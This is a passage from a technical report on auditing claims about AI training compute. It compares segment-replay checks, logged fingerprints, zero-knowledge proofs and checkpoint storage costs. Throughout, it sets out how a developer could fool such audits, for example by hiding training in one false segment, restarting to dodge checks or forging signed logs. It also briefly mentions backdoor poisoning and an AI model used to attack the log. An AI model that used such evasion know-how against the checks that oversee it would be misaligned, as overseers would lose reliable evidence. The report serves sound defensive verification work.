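Su and colleagues build this continuity check into their scheme. The developer commits to a single ordered list of states, so the end of one segment and the start of the next are the same entry. Before drawing any segments, the verifier confirms that the first entry matches the declared starting model and that the last matches the model the developer returned. Each entry includes the optimizer state if there is one. But in SciCheck, the record of a segment's end contains only the weights, so a developer could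 change the optimizer state between two segments and still pass the continuity check.

In a continuous chain of segments, a developer that wants to pass off a small run as the history of a large model needs at least one false segment to connect the two. If there is only one, random checks will probably miss it. The chance of finding it is 3 percent with 29 checks in the example run, and was between 1.5 and 12 percent in SciCheck's experiments. Checking later segments doesn't reveal the deception either. Xia and colleagues note that a step computed correctly from tampered weights is still correct.

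A developer can hide weeks of undeclared training in one false segment, so the share of false segments is a poor guide to the amount of hidden compute. The weights would probably change much more in that segment than in its neighbors, and Proof-of-Learning's rule of checking the largest changes first would select it. If the developer spread the change over a tenth of the segments to avoid a visible jump, 29 random draws would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A verifier should therefore replay both the segments with the largest changes and a random selection.

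This combination is harder to use when the developer deletes checkpoints, because the verifier must learn how far the weights moved in each segment before the deletion. If the verifier relies on figures the developer reports, it can later confirm them only for the segments whose checkpoints were kept.

### Runs that pass over the data once

SciCheck saved storage in its tests because the runs had 25 epochs and the developer never had to keep much more than one epoch's checkpoints at a time. Large language models often go through their data about once, so the first commitment would come at the end of training. The developer would have to store every checkpoint until then, which for the example run means petabytes.

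An epoch means little in such cases. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. The run covered 89 percent of the prepared data in 80,957 steps, so it never completed an epoch. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, about 810 in all, and computed a hash of the training state at every step.

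Developers of such models can commit after a fixed number of steps instead. If the developer of the example run committed after every 50 segments, or about every three and a half days, then with an expected 29 checks it would need to store the records of about 80 segments at the end of the run instead of 937. It could even commit after each segment and delete most records within minutes. Because each segment has an independent chance of being checked, committing more often would not help the developer predict later draws.

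Frequent draws give a developer a new way to cheat. If it learns that the verifier will check a false segment, it could claim a hardware failure, discard that part of the run, and resume from an earlier checkpoint. Restarts are common in honest training. Donaghy and colleagues, for example, completed their run in seven parts, and each restart repeated some steps, which let them check that the hashes matched. The verifier should therefore insist on replaying every segment it has drawn, even if the developer later abandons it.

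Early deletion would also interfere with the methods from 2023. The memorization test compares the weights at both ends of every segment, so the verifier would have to run it before the developer deleted them. Shavit's chip snapshots pose a bigger problem. At his suggested rate, the example run's chips would take about 110 snapshots during every segment. The developer can't know which snapshots inspectors will ask about, so it would have to keep all its checkpoints until the inspectors had chosen their chips for that month.

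Donaghy and colleagues avoid sampling because, they point out, a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, and checks of randomly chosen segments could miss those examples. They published the data, the checkpoints and a program that lets anyone replay a single step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Many volunteers, each checking some steps, could together cover the whole run. To make this possible, the team extended the RepOps library, which could previously use only one GPU at a time, to a cluster of 48.

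Training was about five times slower than with standard software because replay had to be exact on such varied hardware. A company that wants to keep its data and weights secret also couldn't open its records to volunteers. There is little need to check every training step to verify a compute claim.

### ReplayAudit: drawing suspicious steps more often

Xia and colleagues examine whether a verifier needs fewer checks if it favors steps that look unusual. In their setting, a client pays a provider to fine-tune a language model and wants to know whether the provider did the work. The provider trains only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, so a full checkpoint of what it trains takes about 60 megabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. That is small enough for the provider to save one every five steps.

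For every step, the provider also records the loss and the size of the weight update. After the last step, it commits to all its records at once, which Xia and colleagues call sealing. The auditor then ranks the steps by how much their loss changes and update sizes differ from typical values. It makes about 80 percent of its draws from the most unusual 15 percent of steps and the rest from the remaining steps. To check a step, the auditor replays training from the last checkpoint before that step and compares the results with the sealed records.

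In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the experimenters tampered with 3 of 100 steps by misreporting a loss, misreporting an update size and skipping an update. The auditor drew ten steps. The first seven passed, but the eighth was the one with the misreported update size. The recorded size was 0, while the replay produced 0.085. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. The auditor had to replay 34 steps to check 8 because it can't jump straight to a step between checkpoints.

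Xia and colleagues then compared audit times for ranked and uniform draws on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps. For each kind of tampering, they calculated how many draws would give at least a 90 percent chance of selecting a tampered step, and timed a complete audit with that many draws on an untampered run.

| Tampering | Tampered steps among the most unusual 15% | Draws, uniform | Draws, ranked | Change in audit time |
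|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The savings depend on tampering leaving visible traces. Steps with an inflated learning rate often stood out, but skipped updates usually did not. In six longer runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, three for each kind of tampering, Xia and colleagues found 9 of 15 steps with an inflated learning rate in the unusual group, compared with 1 of 15 skipped updates. The calculation also used the positions of the tampered steps, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

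This is a poor result for checking compute claims, since a provider that overstates its compute would want to hide skipped work. The provider also writes the figures that determine the ranking. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for tampered steps with inconspicuous ones, the ranked method needed 92 draws in a 200-step run, compared with 74 for uniform draws. Uniform draws are the safer basis for a compute audit, and a verifier can also check a few unusual steps.

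Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on matching chips and software, using models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Every step agreed with the original bit for bit, so the auditor did not need to allow for numerical differences. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training this way took 13 to 50 percent longer, depending on the length of the texts. Hashing and record-keeping accounted for less than 1 percent.

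A passed audit shows that the checked steps agree with the sealed records. Xia and colleagues say it does not establish how much computation the provider used. The provider could have done other training that it never recorded.

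## Training Witnesses: fingerprints in place of stored weights

SciCheck and ReplayAudit both require the developer to save weights before anyone knows which ones the verifier will need. Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma, avoids most of that storage by running the check while the weights are still in the chips' memory. A program on the developer's own machines adds an entry to a signed log at every step, replays about 1 percent of the steps as soon as they finish, and then lets the chips overwrite the weights. Liu and Sharma designed it for academic research, where reviewers can't afford to repeat the training behind each paper.

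### What the log records at each step

The program builds each entry in this order:

1. Before the step, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch.
2. After the step, it records a fingerprint of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
3. It hashes these values together with the previous entry and a one-time number for the run, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If that number is at most 0.01, it replays the step.
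4. In a replay, it runs the step again from the old state and compares the fingerprint and the whole optimizer state with the first result. It also picks one weight at random and logs its value from both computations.
5. If the developer wants to release a checkpoint, the program adds a full hash of the weights and the values of a few randomly chosen ones.

The program signs each entry with a key that it uses only once. Until a step's results are in the log, the developer can't tell whether the program will check that step. The developer also can't try different versions of an entry until one avoids the check, because the hash in the third step includes a secret that changes after every use.

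An aborted run counts as a failure, so the developer can't restart to seek luckier draws. A run interrupted as often as Llama 3's would need a rule for resuming without a new draw.

The replay runs a compiled copy of the declared training step, whose only inputs are the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. The program also measures the size of the compiled code, because a developer could otherwise hide training data inside it.

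The verifier receives the log during the run, checks the signatures and the draws, and confirms that each step starts from the fingerprint the previous step ended with. It also looks for the finished model's fingerprint in the log. These checks take one pass on a single processor core.

### How a fingerprint reveals a changed weight

An ordinary hash of all the weights would reveal any change, but computing one at every step would be slow. The program therefore first shrinks each weight matrix *W* by multiplying it by a fixed matrix *Q*:

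*R* = *W* · *Q*

The columns of *Q* are random vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Multiplying the weights by *Q* reduces each row to a few numbers, one per column of *Q*. Chips do this multiplication quickly, and the program then has to hash only the much smaller results.

Suppose a row has four weights, (0.3, −0.5, 0.2, 0.7), and the only direction is (0.1, 0.7, −0.5, 0.5). Their dot product is 0.03 − 0.35 − 0.10 + 0.35 = −0.07. Raising the second weight to −0.49 changes the result to −0.063, which changes the hash. A cheater could hide this only by changing another weight to compensate, such as raising the third to 0.214.

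With ℓ directions, a cheater has to change at least ℓ + 1 weights in the same row for the effects to cancel out. If a row has 16,384 weights and there are 164 directions (about 1 percent as many), the cheater has to change at least 165 weights. The random weight in the fourth step provides a second check, because the program is more likely to pick a changed weight when the cheater has changed more of them.

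The mathematical guarantee is modest. If a cheater alters only 165 weights in every row, 1 percent of the model changes, so checking a single random weight has a 1 percent chance of detecting it, and only if the program replays that step. But undeclared training normally changes almost every weight, so a replay would almost certainly detect it.

### Hashes of the data and the optimizer state

An ordinary hash fixes the contents of each batch. The program also hashes every stretch of consecutive tokens of a set length, so anyone who has a suspect text can hash its stretches the same way and search the log for them. A match shows that the developer trained on the text. If there is no match, the text was not in the logged data, at least not word for word. Hashing every stretch produces nearly one hash per token. At 8 bytes each, the example run's hashes would fill about 120 terabytes, so the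 log is large, though smaller than the stored weights.

The program hashes the optimizer state by mixing its numbers with random values that the developer never sees. A changed state has at most a one-half chance of going undetected in each round of mixing, so the chance that it goes undetected in all 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The program then discards the random values, so nobody can recompute the hash later from a saved copy of the state.

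### Many small frauds and one large one

If replaying a false step always exposes it, a verifier who replays 1 percent of the steps has a 95 percent chance of catching a developer whose run contains 299 false ones, by the same bound as for SciCheck's segments. In the example run, 299 steps are 0.03 percent of the training, and replaying 1 percent takes about 16 hours on the original hardware. Replaying 29 segments of 1,000 steps takes three times as long and gives the same chance only if a tenth of the run is false.

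However, a single false step goes undetected 99 percent of the time. As in SciCheck, that step could hide weeks of undeclared training. But here the verifier can't look for the largest jump, because a hashed fingerprint shows only that the weights changed, not by how much. The program could also log how far the weights moved, which would take only a few bytes per step and seems necessary for compute claims.

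### The tests

Liu and Sharma added, removed and substituted training data while the program checked 1 percent of updates. They report near-certain detection of all three kinds of change whenever the amount was large enough to poison a model, at rates close to those they predicted from theory. The memorization test of Choi and colleagues did worse overall. In another comparison, Training Witnesses was much faster than a system that copies the full training state at every step and replays some of the steps. Liu and Sharma spread their changes evenly over the run, so these results are little evidence of how well the program would detect a fraud concentrated in one step.

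In another test, they altered an honestly trained 100-million-parameter model's answers to chosen texts, using only changes that the fingerprint should ignore. The fingerprint still differed every time. It would have stayed the same in exact arithmetic, so rounding errors probably caused the difference, and an attacker who controlled the rounding might avoid detection. The full hash in the log would still expose a model swapped after the run.

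For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split between two H100 chips, the system needed at most 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory of normal training. This test covered 100 million tokens, which the example run would process in about six steps. A 19 percent slowdown, close to the 20 percent overhead that Shavit expected developers to resist, would add 12 days to the example run.

Much of the overhead comes from copying the optimizer state out of the chips in case the program needs it for a replay. The developer can copy it only every *N* steps and replay from the last copy, at an average cost per step of

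γ/*N* + ½ · *p* · ε · (*N* − 1)

where γ is the cost of one copy, *p* the share of steps checked and ε the cost of replaying one step. The second term covers the extra steps between the last copy and the one under test. If a copy costs a tenth of a training step, copying every fifth step cuts this cost from 10 to 4 percent of training time.

### A checking program on the developer's machine

Training Witnesses assumes that the developer can't tamper with the checking program, even though it runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma hide the signing keys in deliberately obscure code, a method called white-box cryptography, and assume that the developer can't extract, imitate or alter this code without invalidating the log. The program also shares a Python interpreter with the developer's own code, so it keeps checking that nobody has modified its functions, a protection Liu and Sharma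 call best-effort.

Their security proof relies on a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program correctly. The overheads they measured are for a weaker version without this guarantee. To test the weaker version, they had the AI model Kimi K3 spend eight hours trying to produce a false log that would pass, and it did not succeed. They did not do a full professional security audit.

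A developer that extracted the keys could invent the whole log, with draws that always miss the false steps and replays that always succeed. The verifier would not detect this, because it checks only that the hashes and signatures are consistent with one another and with the first and last weights. In Proof-of-Learning, the verifier runs the replay on its own machines instead, so even a developer with complete control over its own hardware has to produce weights that pass the replay.

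An academic group probably wouldn't go to this trouble for a paper, but a company hiding a run above a legal threshold has skilled engineers, full access to the hardware and much more to gain. A regulator would therefore need to put the program in tamper-resistant hardware, or have the developer keep some full checkpoints that the verifier can replay elsewhere.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

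A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a computation on hidden inputs gave a stated result. The developer translates the computation into equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy them, without revealing those values. The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's machine. Checking the proof often takes less than a second, but producing it takes far more computation.

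The first practical proof systems for training appeared in 2023 and handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (2023) extended the method to neural networks by combining the proofs for many layers and steps, so that the developer can generate them in parallel. Liu and Sharma put its proving time at under a second per update for 10 million parameters. Other systems were far slower. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen (2024) needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving as many steps as the example run has would take 26 years, even though the classifier has only one forty-thousandth as many parameters as the example model.

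Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by not proving the training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. They estimate from separately timed operations that this proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. The proof doesn't show how many steps the training took, so it can't support a compute claim by itself, but it might allow a memorization test on checkpoints the developer wants to keep secret. With a sample of 4.9 million tokens, as in the GPT-2 experiment, each 13-billion-parameter checkpoint would take about two weeks on one GPU.

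### The 2026 proposal for frontier runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that zero-knowledge proofs could verify the training of even the largest dense models. Earlier systems replace floating-point numbers with integers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips ran. The new proposal covers the actual floating-point operations but checks only a random sample of them.

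Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of one training step. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device on the network, ideally owned by the auditor, separately hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to fabricate a run. When the auditor picks a step, the developer runs it again from saved weights and proves that randomly chosen entries in the results are correct. If 1 percent of a result's entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random draws miss them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

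Most of the proposal's figures are projections for a model the size of Llama 3 405B with a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 8 H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | projected for an optimized program |
| Proof of one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | projected |
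| A mix of small and large checks over 100,000 steps | $326,000 | projected |
| Total cost to the developer | about 2–10% of the budget | projected |

The measured slowdown rose with the length of the texts, from 1.6 percent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 percent at 8,192. These figures apply to one way of dividing a model among chips. Another common way, tensor parallelism, splits individual matrix multiplications. With tensor parallelism, the repeatable settings cut communication speed between chips by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this loss.

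The projected cost of a full-step proof also looks too low for a real run, because the calculation uses a batch of 2,048 tokens, while a step of the example run processes 16 million. An auditor would have to pay much more for a proof of the whole step or accept one that covers only a small sample of its data.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving a language model's backward pass in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters, and failure would force a redesign. The proposal also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centers. For now, the title's claim that the method is possible is a research hypothesis backed by a detailed plan.

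Checking for understated compute could be cheaper than checking everything about a run. A model wider than declared has weight matrices of the wrong shape, which a single opened hash reveals. Extra steps produce extra traffic on the network device. If the developer used α times the declared data, each randomly opened input has a 1 − 1/α chance of falling outside the committed dataset, so *Q* openings catch the developer with probability

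1 − α^(−*Q*)

Seven openings give a 99 percent chance of catching a developer that used twice the declared data, and 49 give the same chance for an excess of 10 percent. Each proof can also carry a running total of FLOP, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the declared limit. A compute-only audit is projected to cost $15,000 to $25,000. These checks cover only the monitored network, so they would not detect a separate run on other machines.

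### Checking during the run or afterwards

The proposal also saves storage by keeping only recent weights. At 810 gigabytes per copy, the last 100 steps fill 81 terabytes. In the example run, 100 steps take ten minutes, so the auditor would have to choose a step before the developer overwrote its weights. Older steps can be checked only if the developer has kept either every copy of the weights or full checkpoints from which it can repeat the training exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore suggest a separate draw for each window of steps, with a missed deadline counting as a failure.

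Deleting weights quickly makes it harder to distinguish a hardware fault from fraud. The same paper puts the rate of silent errors, where a chip returns a wrong result without warning, at about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the example run of 25 million GPU-hours would have 250 to 2,500 silent errors. If each one changes the result of a single step, a program that replays 1 percent of the steps will find between 2 and 25 mismatches in an honest run, but Training Witnesses rejects a log after one. To determine whether a fault or fraud caused a mismatch, an investigator needs the weights, optimizer state and batch from that step. The program still has them when it finds the mismatch and should save them.

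A developer that keeps no weights also rules out tests invented later. The memorization test did not exist when Jia and colleagues published Proof-of-Learning in 2021. A verifier could still apply it to a run from that year if the developer had kept the checkpoints and data, but not if it had kept only fingerprints, which can't predict text. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limitation, because although an old proof remains valid, the developer can't prove anything new about weights it has deleted.

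Flaws discovered later cause a similar problem. If someone finds in 2028 that a developer could have fooled the checking program, every log from that version becomes doubtful, and nobody can repeat the checks. With stored checkpoints, a verifier could fix its software and replay the segments.

Fingerprints are more useful alongside at least a few full checkpoints. Anyone with the directions in *Q* can recompute the fingerprint of a saved checkpoint and find its place in the log. If replay is exact, the verifier can then replay from that checkpoint and compare the resulting weights with the log after every step, instead of waiting for the next checkpoint. The verifier can't use the log to check the saved optimizer state, because the program has discarded the random values used to hash it. To allow that check, the developer would have to add an ordinary hash of the optimizer state for each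 checkpoint it keeps.

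## What it would cost to keep the records of a large run

Unlike fingerprints, full checkpoints allow for tests that nobody has invented yet, but they take up far more space. For the example run, saving a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps would take about 4.5 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Storing them for five years in a cheap archive class of cloud storage would cost roughly $300,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of training. A thorough set of replays would cost about ten times as much as the storage. All figures for the example run are calculated from its assumed dimensions and published list prices, not measured.

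### The size of a checkpoint

One full checkpoint of the example model takes 4.8 terabytes, or 12 bytes per parameter. Four bytes hold the weight as a 32-bit number, and the optimizer's two running averages take four bytes each. A copy of the weights alone, rounded to 16 bits, takes 0.8 terabytes and is enough for the memorization test but not for a replay.

Real checkpoints are often somewhat larger than the example's. The industry group MLCommons, which runs a benchmark for storage systems, gives 5.29 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters, or 13 bytes per parameter. Lockwood, in notes on storage for training language models, uses a rule of thumb of 16 bytes, which would bring the example's checkpoint to 6.4 terabytes and raise every checkpoint cost below by a third. For the benchmark's model with one trillion parameters, MLCommons gives 15 terabytes and OpenSFS (2026) gives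 18.

If the example run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it produces about 938 checkpoints, which take up 4.5 petabytes. The 16-bit weights alone would take up 0.75 petabytes. Chip snapshots of the kind Shavit proposes would add only about as much data as one full checkpoint, because at his suggested rate the run's chips would save about 104,000 snapshots of 50 megabytes each.

### Text, images, video and reinforcement learning

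The training text is small compared with the checkpoints. At 4 bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take 60 terabytes, about as much as 12 checkpoints. If the developer stores the text in the order in which the model saw it, recording the order takes no extra space. A developer that already keeps its checkpoints therefore saves almost no space by keeping only a sample of the text, although it may have other reasons to, such as confidentiality.

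Training data can take more storage than checkpoints when it includes images or video. Zheng (2025), in *Beyond Throughput*, puts a typical training photo at about 200 kilobytes and a biomedical scan at 100 to 150 megabytes, while a passage of 8,192 tokens takes about 33 kilobytes. A billion photos would fill 200 terabytes. Two million hours of video at 5 megabits per second would fill 4.5 petabytes, as much as all the checkpoints of the example run. The developer may well keep its video collection for the next model anyway, in which case the record only needs to add a list of the clips in each batch and hashes to show that the clips haven't changed.

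In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so the developer has to save that data during the run or lose it. A trillion generated tokens take only 8 terabytes, at 4 bytes for each token and 4 for the probability the model gave it. If the model learns by working with software, repeating a task may also require the files the task started with. For a million tasks with one gigabyte of files each, that would be a petabyte, though tasks that share the same starting files would need much less.

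### Storage prices

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in Iowa at $0.020 per gigabyte per month and archive storage at $0.0012. nOps' *Google Cloud Storage Pricing 2026* gives the same rates. At these rates, storing the example run's records would cost the following amounts.

| Record | Size | Standard, 1 year | Standard, 5 years | Archive, 1 year | Archive, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
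| All training text | 60 TB | $14,000 | $72,000 | $900 | $4,300 |
| 16-bit weights every 1,000 steps | 0.75 PB | $180,000 | $900,000 | $11,000 | $54,000 |
| Full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 4.5 PB | $1.1 million | $5.4 million | $65,000 | $324,000 |
| Full checkpoint every 100 steps | 45 PB | $10.8 million | $54 million | $650,000 | $3.2 million |

Amazon's prices are similar. The cost-management company CloudZero puts them at $0.021 to $0.023 for standard storage, depending on volume, and $0.00099 for the cheapest archive. A developer with petabytes to store may pay less than the list price, or use its own disks.

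The example run takes 25 million chip-hours, which would cost $50 million to $100 million at an assumed $2 to $4 per chip-hour. The upper end matches the budget that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assumed for a model of about this size. If the run costs $50 million, keeping a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps for five years adds 11 percent to that cost in standard storage and 0.65 percent in archive storage. Only archive storage stays below the 1 percent that Shavit gave as an example of a tolerable overhead.

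Archive storage has a minimum term of 365 days at Google Cloud and 180 days for the cheapest class in AWS's *Amazon S3* price list. A customer who deletes a file sooner from Amazon's archive still pays for the remaining days. The minimum term hardly matters, because a year in Google's archive costs less than a month of its standard storage. Archiving therefore makes sense even for a developer that expects to delete its checkpoints after a few months.

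Retrieving archived files takes time and money. Standard retrieval from Amazon's cheapest archive takes up to 12 hours, according to CloudZero, and the cheaper bulk retrieval can take up to 48. AWS also charges for both the archived file and the temporary copy. Suppose a verifier makes 59 checks, which gives it a 95 percent chance of catching a developer whose record is 5 percent false. The developer would have to restore the checkpoints at both ends of each segment checked, up to 118 checkpoints or 566 terabytes in total. A month of temporary storage would cost about $12,000, and retrieval another $1,400 to $11,000 depending on speed. If the verifier's cluster is somewhere else, sending the files over the internet would add about $51,000 at $0.09 per gigabyte, the rate AWS uses in one of its examples.

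### How often to save

Those 59 replays would take 6.3 percent of the run's computation, or about $3.1 million at $2 per chip-hour. The developer can reduce that cost by keeping more checkpoints, because shorter segments take less time to replay. If the run has *m* segments, each checkpoint has size *S*, and the verifier makes *n* checks, then

storage = *m* · *S*

share of the run replayed = *n* / *m*

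The product of the two is *n* · *S*, whatever the interval. Saving ten times as often therefore takes ten times the storage and a tenth of the replay. The table shows this tradeoff for the example run, with 59 checks, five years of archive storage and a training cost of $50 million.

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Cost of storage | Share replayed | Cost of replay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
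| 5,000 | 0.9 PB | $65,000 | 31% | $15.7 million | $15.8 million |
| 1,000 | 4.5 PB | $324,000 | 6.3% | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| 320 | 14 PB | $1.0 million | 2.0% | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 100 | 45 PB | $3.2 million | 0.63% | $0.3 million | $3.6 million |

The total is lowest when storage and replay cost the same, which happens at

*m* = √(*n* · *C* / *a*)

where *C* is the cost of the whole training run and *a* the cost of keeping one checkpoint for the full period. With *a* at $346, the formula gives about 2,900 checkpoints, or one every 320 steps.

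A verifier of compute claims needs only nine checks to catch fabrication beyond the European Commission's 30 percent margin. With nine checks, the best interval between checkpoints is about 820 steps, and storage and replay together cost about $790,000, or 1.6 percent of the training cost.

The formula adds up costs that different parties may bear. If the developer pays for storage and a regulator pays for the replays, the developer will want to save checkpoints less often than the regulator would like. A retention rule would therefore have to set the interval between checkpoints. The formula also leaves out the time needed to load a checkpoint onto thousands of chips and start the job. If that takes ten minutes, a 100-step replay takes twice as long as assumed in the table, so very short segments are less attractive than they look.

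### Time lost to saving and hashing

Keeping checkpoints should hardly slow training, because developers already save them often in case of failures. MLCommons uses a rule of thumb of about 20 saves between expected failures. From the failures in Meta's Llama 3 run, it calculates that a run on 16,000 chips needs 155 saves a day, or one every 9.3 minutes. The example run takes 93 steps between saves and would write about 10,000 checkpoints over its 65 days. The developer would only have to keep about every eleventh checkpoint to have one for every 1,000 steps.

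Large commercial runs also save checkpoints often. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, by the storage vendor VAST Data, covers more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production runs, an average of over 2,100 per run. The models had between 45 billion and more than a trillion parameters.

MLCommons calculates that if a 16,000-chip run stops training during every save, each save can take at most 28 seconds if the run is to lose no more than 5 percent of its time. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports that part of one supercomputer's storage system can save a full checkpoint of Llama 3 405B in under 10 seconds. Many developers shorten the pause further by saving in the background. Lockwood explains that the chips then stop only while they copy the checkpoint to the memory of their host computers, which write it to storage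 after training resumes.

The developer then has to move some of these checkpoints to long-term storage. Moving one every 100 minutes requires an average of 0.8 gigabytes per second. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports that cloud-style object storage reached 133 gibibytes per second for checkpoint writes in benchmark tests, so this is a light load.

Hashing is also quick if the chips share the work. Each of the example run's 16,000 chips would hash about 300 megabytes, which takes 0.3 seconds at an assumed gigabyte per second, and the developer would then hash the 16,000 results together. Even if training stopped during hashing, one checkpoint every 1,000 steps would add only 0.005 percent to training time. A scheme that required hashing at every step would add about 5 percent.

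### AFTUNE: committing to more states than the developer stores

A developer can publish the hash of a state, delete the state, and recompute it if the verifier asks for it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in AFTUNE, a system for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model but cannot see its weights. The checks run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to the client which program it is running. The environment used in the experiments had only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model. AFTUNE therefore divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. The provider records what passes between neighboring blocks, so the environment can check one block without loading the rest of the model.

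The total storage is

storage = ⌈*T* / *B*_S⌉ / *I*_C · (|θ| + |*s*|) + (⌈*L* / *B*_L⌉ + 1) · *T* · (|*x*| + |∇*x*|)

*T* is the number of steps and *L* is the number of layers. Each block covers *B*_S steps and *B*_L layers. The first term is for checkpoints, where |θ| is the size of the weights and |*s*| is the size of the optimizer state. The provider can save storage by keeping a checkpoint only every *I*_C blocks. The second term is for the values that pass between blocks at every step, where |*x*| is the size of the layers' outputs and |∇*x*| is the size of the gradients.

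Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 2,048 examples, which took 115 seconds without any recording.

| What a check covers | Storage | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, one step | 553 GB | 64% |
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 304 GB | 28% |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 206 GB | 17% |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 179 GB | 11% |

Hashing usually accounted for most of the slowdown. These tests used the simplest kind of optimizer. Using AdamW on an 8-billion-parameter model raised storage from 146 to 207 gigabytes and the slowdown from 21 to 33 percent. The checks were slow because the protected environment ran on a CPU instead of a GPU. For the 14-billion-parameter model, checking a single block of 4 layers and 16 steps took 122 seconds, longer than the whole training job.

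The edges between blocks would take too much storage to record in a large pretraining run. With Llama 3 405B's dimensions and blocks of four layers, the second term of the formula is about 35 terabytes per step of the example run, or 32,000 petabytes in total.

Storing only some of the checkpoints works much better at this scale. Suppose the developer of the example run publishes a hash of its full state every 100 steps but stores only every tenth state. When the verifier picks a 100-step segment, the developer loads the last stored checkpoint before it and recomputes the steps in between, 450 on average. The verifier confirms that the result matches the published hash, then replays the segment. With 59 checks, the developer's recomputation takes 2.8 percent of the run's compute and the verifier's replay takes 0.6 percent. The total of 3.4 percent is little more than half the 6.3 percent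 for 1,000-step segments, with the same 4.5 petabytes of storage.

The recomputed state must match the original in every bit, or the hashes will differ. Some operations on some chips have no exactly repeatable version. Jin and colleagues put the layers that use these operations into separate blocks and save those at every block boundary.

Choi and colleagues suggest a similar method that doesn't need exact repetition. The developer reruns the chosen segment on its own cluster and saves checkpoints more often. The verifier then tests the shorter stretches between these checkpoints, and the two parties can keep dividing a stretch until it is short enough for the verifier to replay. But the developer makes the extra checkpoints after it knows which segment the verifier chose. If the segment is false, the developer could make nine of ten stretches genuine and put the whole discrepancy into the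 tenth. A verifier that replays only one stretch should therefore choose the one in which the weights moved most.

### Compressing and thinning the checkpoints

Consecutive checkpoints resemble each other, so a developer could store one in full and only the differences for the next few. Weights usually move little over 1,000 steps late in training, so the leading digits of most of them stay the same and the differences compress well. But storing differences would not shrink the running average of recent gradients, which makes up a third of the checkpoint. If the old average counts for nine tenths at each step, its share after 1,000 steps is 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46, so virtually nothing of the earlier value is left.

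Rounding all the saved numbers to 16 bits, as Jia and colleagues did with weights, would halve the checkpoint's size. However, a replay that starts from rounded weights won't match the original run exactly, so the verifier can't simply compare hashes. The developer could avoid this by continuing the original run from the rounded checkpoint, provided that this doesn't harm the model.

A developer can also delete most of its checkpoints once an agreed period for audits has passed. Suppose the developer of the example run archives all 938 for a year and then keeps every tenth for four more. The five-year cost falls from $324,000 to about $91,000. If someone later questions a particular segment, the developer has to recompute 4,500 steps on average to reach its start. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $240,000, slightly more than the plan saves. Deleting checkpoints makes more sense with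 standard storage, where the same plan saves almost $3.9 million.

Nguyen and colleagues propose deleting checkpoints during the run, which saves more space. The developer in the example would need only about 0.4 petabytes with a commitment every 50 segments.

### Small runs and mixture-of-experts models

Storage is more expensive relative to training for small runs. If developers train larger models on proportionally more data, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, while checkpoint size grows only in proportion to the parameter count. A model with 1 billion parameters and the same number of tokens per parameter as the example would train on 37.5 billion tokens, at a cost of about $310 at $2 per chip-hour. Keeping 938 full checkpoints in the archive for five years would cost about $810.

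The cost of keeping records matters for Shavit's proposal, under which developers keep a transcript of everything they train on monitored chips. For small runs, a few checkpoints would be enough. Twenty checkpoints of the small model would cost $17 to store for five years, and a verifier with doubts could replay all the segments between them for the cost of the original training.

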